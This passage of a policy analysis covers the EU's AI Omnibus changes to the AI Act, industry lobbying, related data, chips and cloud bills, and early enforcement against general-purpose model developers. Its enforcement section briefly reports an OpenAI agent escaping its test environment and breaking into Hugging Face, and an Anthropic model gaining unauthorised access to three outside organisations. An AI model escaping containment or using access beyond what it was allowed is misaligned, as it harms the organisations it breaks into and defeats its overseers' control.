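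It is hard to say how much of this industry achieved. The seven chief executives' opinion piece came too late to explain a postponement that the Commission had proposed the previous November. The 2025 letter could have had more influence, since the Commission at first refused a pause and then proposed one. But a postponement might well have come without the letter, because the German government was independently pushing for lighter rules and the Commission had a practical reason to act. The technical standards were late, as were many of the national authorities, and according to the regulation's preamble these delays had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

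Industry probably had more influence on the change for machinery. The Commission proposed amending the AI Act and an aviation law, while the final version also amends the Machinery Regulation. Negotiators agreed to this after companies including Siemens and ASML called for it, although Germany, which has many machine makers, had its own reasons to want it.

### What changed

| Part of the AI Act | 2024 text | After the AI Omnibus |
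|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems by use, such as hiring or credit | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | AI Act and machinery law both apply | Machinery law, with matching AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Simpler quality management system | Companies with fewer than 10 employees | Companies with fewer than 250 employees |
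| Companies with up to about 750 employees | Same treatment as large companies | Simpler documentation and lower maximum fines |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Firms must ensure a sufficient level | Firms must support it, with no guaranteed level |
| Banned practices | Eight | Ten, the new ones from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | From 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

For machinery, the amendments should leave the rules about as strict as before. The maker of a factory press with an AI safety camera will follow one law instead of two, so it will have less duplicated paperwork and fewer authorities to deal with. But the Commission has to write requirements into that law that match the AI Act's on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. The manufacturer will still have to test whether the camera recognises hands in poor light.

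Medical devices, lifts and toys stay under the AI Act. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's duties it can limit for these products because their own safety laws already give equal protection. A narrower definition of "safety component" may help manufacturers sooner, since it can take borderline cases out of the high-risk duties entirely. AI that only improves convenience, performance or the non-safety side of quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.

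For start-ups, the most valuable change may be the simpler quality management system, because setting one up accounts for much of the estimated cost of compliance. Companies with fewer than 250 employees now qualify, provided they have no "partner" or "linked" enterprises. A start-up would generally lose the relief if an industrial group owned a quarter of it. The Commission still has to explain which parts of the system a small company can simplify, and the law sets no deadline for doing so, so nobody can yet estimate the saving.

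The European Union's regulation relies on a Commission recommendation to define "small mid-cap enterprises". These are companies that have outgrown the usual definition of a small or medium-sized business but have fewer than 750 employees and stay below a ceiling on turnover or assets. They can now use a shorter form for their technical documentation and face lower fines for breaking the high-risk rules. A company with a turnover of €100 million previously risked a fine of up to €15 million and now risks up to €3 million. The lower cap does not apply to fines for banned practices.

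The Omnibus also lets more companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health records, to look for bias in their AI. The 2024 text allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. Employers that use hiring software and developers of AI that is subject to few other rules can now do it too, but only where it is strictly necessary and other data would not work.

Lawmakers also added two bans, one on AI that makes realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, and one on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The bans apply to tools built for the purpose and to general image generators that predictably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards against it. A European developer of image models therefore has to pay for filters and monitoring that it might otherwise have skipped. This is a new duty in a law meant to simplify the rules,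 though few founders would call it an obstacle to worthwhile innovation.

The AI Office also gained powers, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the eight main changes. The office now supervises most AI products built by the same company as the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. This should help Mistral, which will deal with one authority for its chatbot instead of several. It does not help a company like Mirakl that builds on another developer's model, although the complaint about differences between national regulators came from Mirakl's Hugo Weber.

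### What the companies asked for

The table combines the two main requests in the "Stop the Clock" letter with those in the May 2026 opinion piece.

| Request | Position in December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year pause in the high-risk duties | 16 months for uses such as hiring, 12 months for AI in products | Partly |
| The same pause for general-purpose models | No pause | No |
| Industrial AI without overlapping rules | One law for machinery; decisions on other products due in 2027 | Partly |
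| "Agile guardrails" in place of detailed requirements | Simpler paperwork for smaller companies only | Mostly not |
| Freedom to pool data and protect intellectual property | Changes to data law under negotiation | Undecided |
| Public support for flagship projects | New chips law under negotiation | Undecided |
| Easier mergers and a single market for savings | Outside the scope of the AI Omnibus | No |

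The Omnibus gave the companies none of these in full, but it came closest on overlapping rules. In the opinion piece on ASML's website, the seven companies asked for industrial AI "without overlapping constraints", and machine makers now largely have that.

The companies got very little on guardrails. A large company that sells hiring software will have to meet almost the same requirements in December 2027 that it would have had to meet in August 2026. Six of the seven companies are far too big for the relief based on company size. That relief fits Fouquet's stated worry about losing entrepreneurs much better than it fits his own company's needs.

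### Whether a delay lowers costs

Suppose a start-up has to spend €200,000 on compliance and its capital costs 10% a year. Delaying that spending by 16 months is worth about €24,000 today. If the start-up would have wasted a quarter of the €200,000 on the wrong tests and documents without a finished standard, getting the standard in time saves another €50,000. On these figures, about two-thirds of the total benefit comes from the standard.

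The Commission had proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council instead made those the fixed start dates. Companies can now budget for a known date, which they could not have done under the Commission's plan. But the duties will begin then even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers amend the Act a second time. Companies that prepared early for August 2026 have good reason to wonder whether lawmakers will delay the duties again.

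Some of the help will also arrive late. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidance on combining the AI Act's procedures with those of product law. Its template for monitoring products after sale is due on 2 September 2027, three months before makers of hiring software need it. Member states got an extra year, until August 2027, to open their regulatory sandboxes.

National authorities may be a bigger problem, because a start-up with a question about its product may have nobody to ask. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing that found only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for supervision by March 2026. The deadline had been August 2025.

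The delay also means that more products will be exempt because they went on sale before the duties started. Selling a single unit before the start date exempts the whole design, though systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A significant redesign ends the exemption, so a start-up that discovers in early 2028 that its hiring software ranks older applicants unfairly has a reason to avoid redesigning it significantly. That would be bad for the applicants and would work against the reform's aim of encouraging innovation.

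A second postponement would be harder to justify than the first. Keeping the August 2026 date would have forced companies to prove compliance without the official means of doing so, but another delay for the same reason would reward companies that had waited both times.

### Reactions, and the data rules still under negotiation

Businesses were less enthusiastic about the extra time than one might expect. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* tells clients to revise their compliance plans, which means more legal work before any saving. Siemens remained critical even after the change for machinery, and the founders who asked for AI funding in November also wanted further cuts to the digital rules.

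Digital-rights groups and the press that covers them have concentrated on the other half of the Commission's November 2025 package, the "data omnibus", which would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies and the Data Act. The German digital-rights news site netzpolitik.org has tagged 23 of its articles on the package with data protection and only nine with the AI Act. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used GDPR requests to find out what data the company held on them and to defend their rights at work. The Commission also made the proposal without a full impact assessment.

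Robin Berjon, a technologist who works on digital policy, objects on economic grounds. Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* finds that only a few of the proposed changes would simplify the rules, and that more of them would work against the Commission's own aims. Berjon thinks companies invest where the rules are clear and enforcement is predictable. Fouquet would probably agree, but not with Berjon's premise that competitiveness requires good regulation.

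The data omnibus may matter more than the AI Omnibus to someone who trains AI models, because it affects which data they can use. Member states agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to make it easier to train AI on personal data but would keep the GDPR's existing definition of such data. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the position to be controversial and adds that member states want stronger protection for trade secrets. That protection would partly answer the seven companies' request about intellectual property.

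The two institutions still have to agree on a text. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a campaign site, counts more than 1,000 amendments from members of Parliament to the GDPR changes alone.

### The technology sovereignty package

Fouquet does not oppose every new EU law. On 3 June 2026 the Commission presented a package to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology, and he called it an important step forward. Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026) describes the package as covering chips, AI, cloud computing and open-source software. The package's two main bills would bring both new rules and new support.

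The Chips Act 2.0 would replace a 2023 law meant to help double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The share is still below 10%. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), the first law focused too much on very large factories and too little on chip design, packaging, materials and demand from industry. The new bill would support companies that buy chips as well as those that produce them.

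This is close to Fouquet's view that customers should come before factories. Techzine's *ASML supports EU cloud plans but warns against bureaucracy* reports that he backed the emphasis on demand. ASML would benefit from new factories whatever prompted them, because they need its machines.

Fouquet objected to the Commission's part in "strategic projects", which would be eligible for state aid. He wrote on LinkedIn that such projects "fundamentally need to respond to the needs of industry", and Sterling reports that he wanted companies to propose them. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) lists the projects as part of the Commission's preferred approach, so lawmakers cannot easily drop them.

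Fouquet has a good argument, since officials are unlikely to know better than a carmaker which chips it will need in 2032. But a company asking for state aid has its own reasons to favour one project over another, and may propose a factory it would have built anyway, so someone acting for taxpayers has to check its proposals. A workable compromise would let companies propose projects and officials refuse them, though this would still involve some of the bureaucracy he dislikes.

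Technology Industries of Finland, a trade association, took a similar position in October. In Evertiq's *Europe's Chips Act 2.0 must start with demand* (2026), the association approves of the framework but says success depends on where the money goes and who decides.

The Cloud and AI Development Act addresses Europe's shortage of computing capacity and its reliance on foreign cloud companies. Part of it would set four assurance levels for cloud services and rules for public bodies that buy them. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European organisations support the bill, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

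In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report written with Zuzanna Warso for the European think tank Open Future, Irion (2026) argues that the bill is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European suppliers. Irion and Warso say it treats dependence on foreign companies as a problem of information security. A public body could then satisfy the rules by checking an American provider's security and keep buying from it. If they are right, European cloud companies would sell little more than they do now, and the bill would do little to fill the gaps Fouquet sees between Europe's market and ASML.

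Neither bill had become law by late November 2026. The Chips Act 2.0 was before Parliament's industry committee. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on 11 November that members of Parliament were pushing to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers.

### Enforcement against general-purpose models

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The transparency duties also began that day, but companies got an extra four months to add machine-readable marks to the output of generators already on sale. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, signed a voluntary code on labelling AI-generated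 content.

The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. A few days earlier, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

On 24 August the AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions about systemic risk for developers of the most capable models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then and now expects developers to have their documents ready.

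A week later, the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 developers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some requests concerned security, while others concerned copyright and went mainly to companies that had not published a summary of their training material or joined voluntary talks with the office. A small company that only builds a product on someone else's model would not have received a letter.

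Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that "the AI Act is fully enforced" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This could be true only of the rules then in force, since the high-risk duties were still more than a year away. Regnier added that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or recall a model.

Henna Virkkunen said in October that the EU AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office had found the documents the two companies supplied voluntarily insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act exempts most testing before a product goes on the market, and OpenAI's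 agent escaped during testing.

The enforcement the Commission had made public by early December consisted of questions, with no fines or recalls. Answering them takes staff time, which Mistral can spare less easily than Google can. But both companies the Commission has named are American, and the incidents that prompted its questions to them did not involve hiring software, factory machines or most other products that European founders sell.
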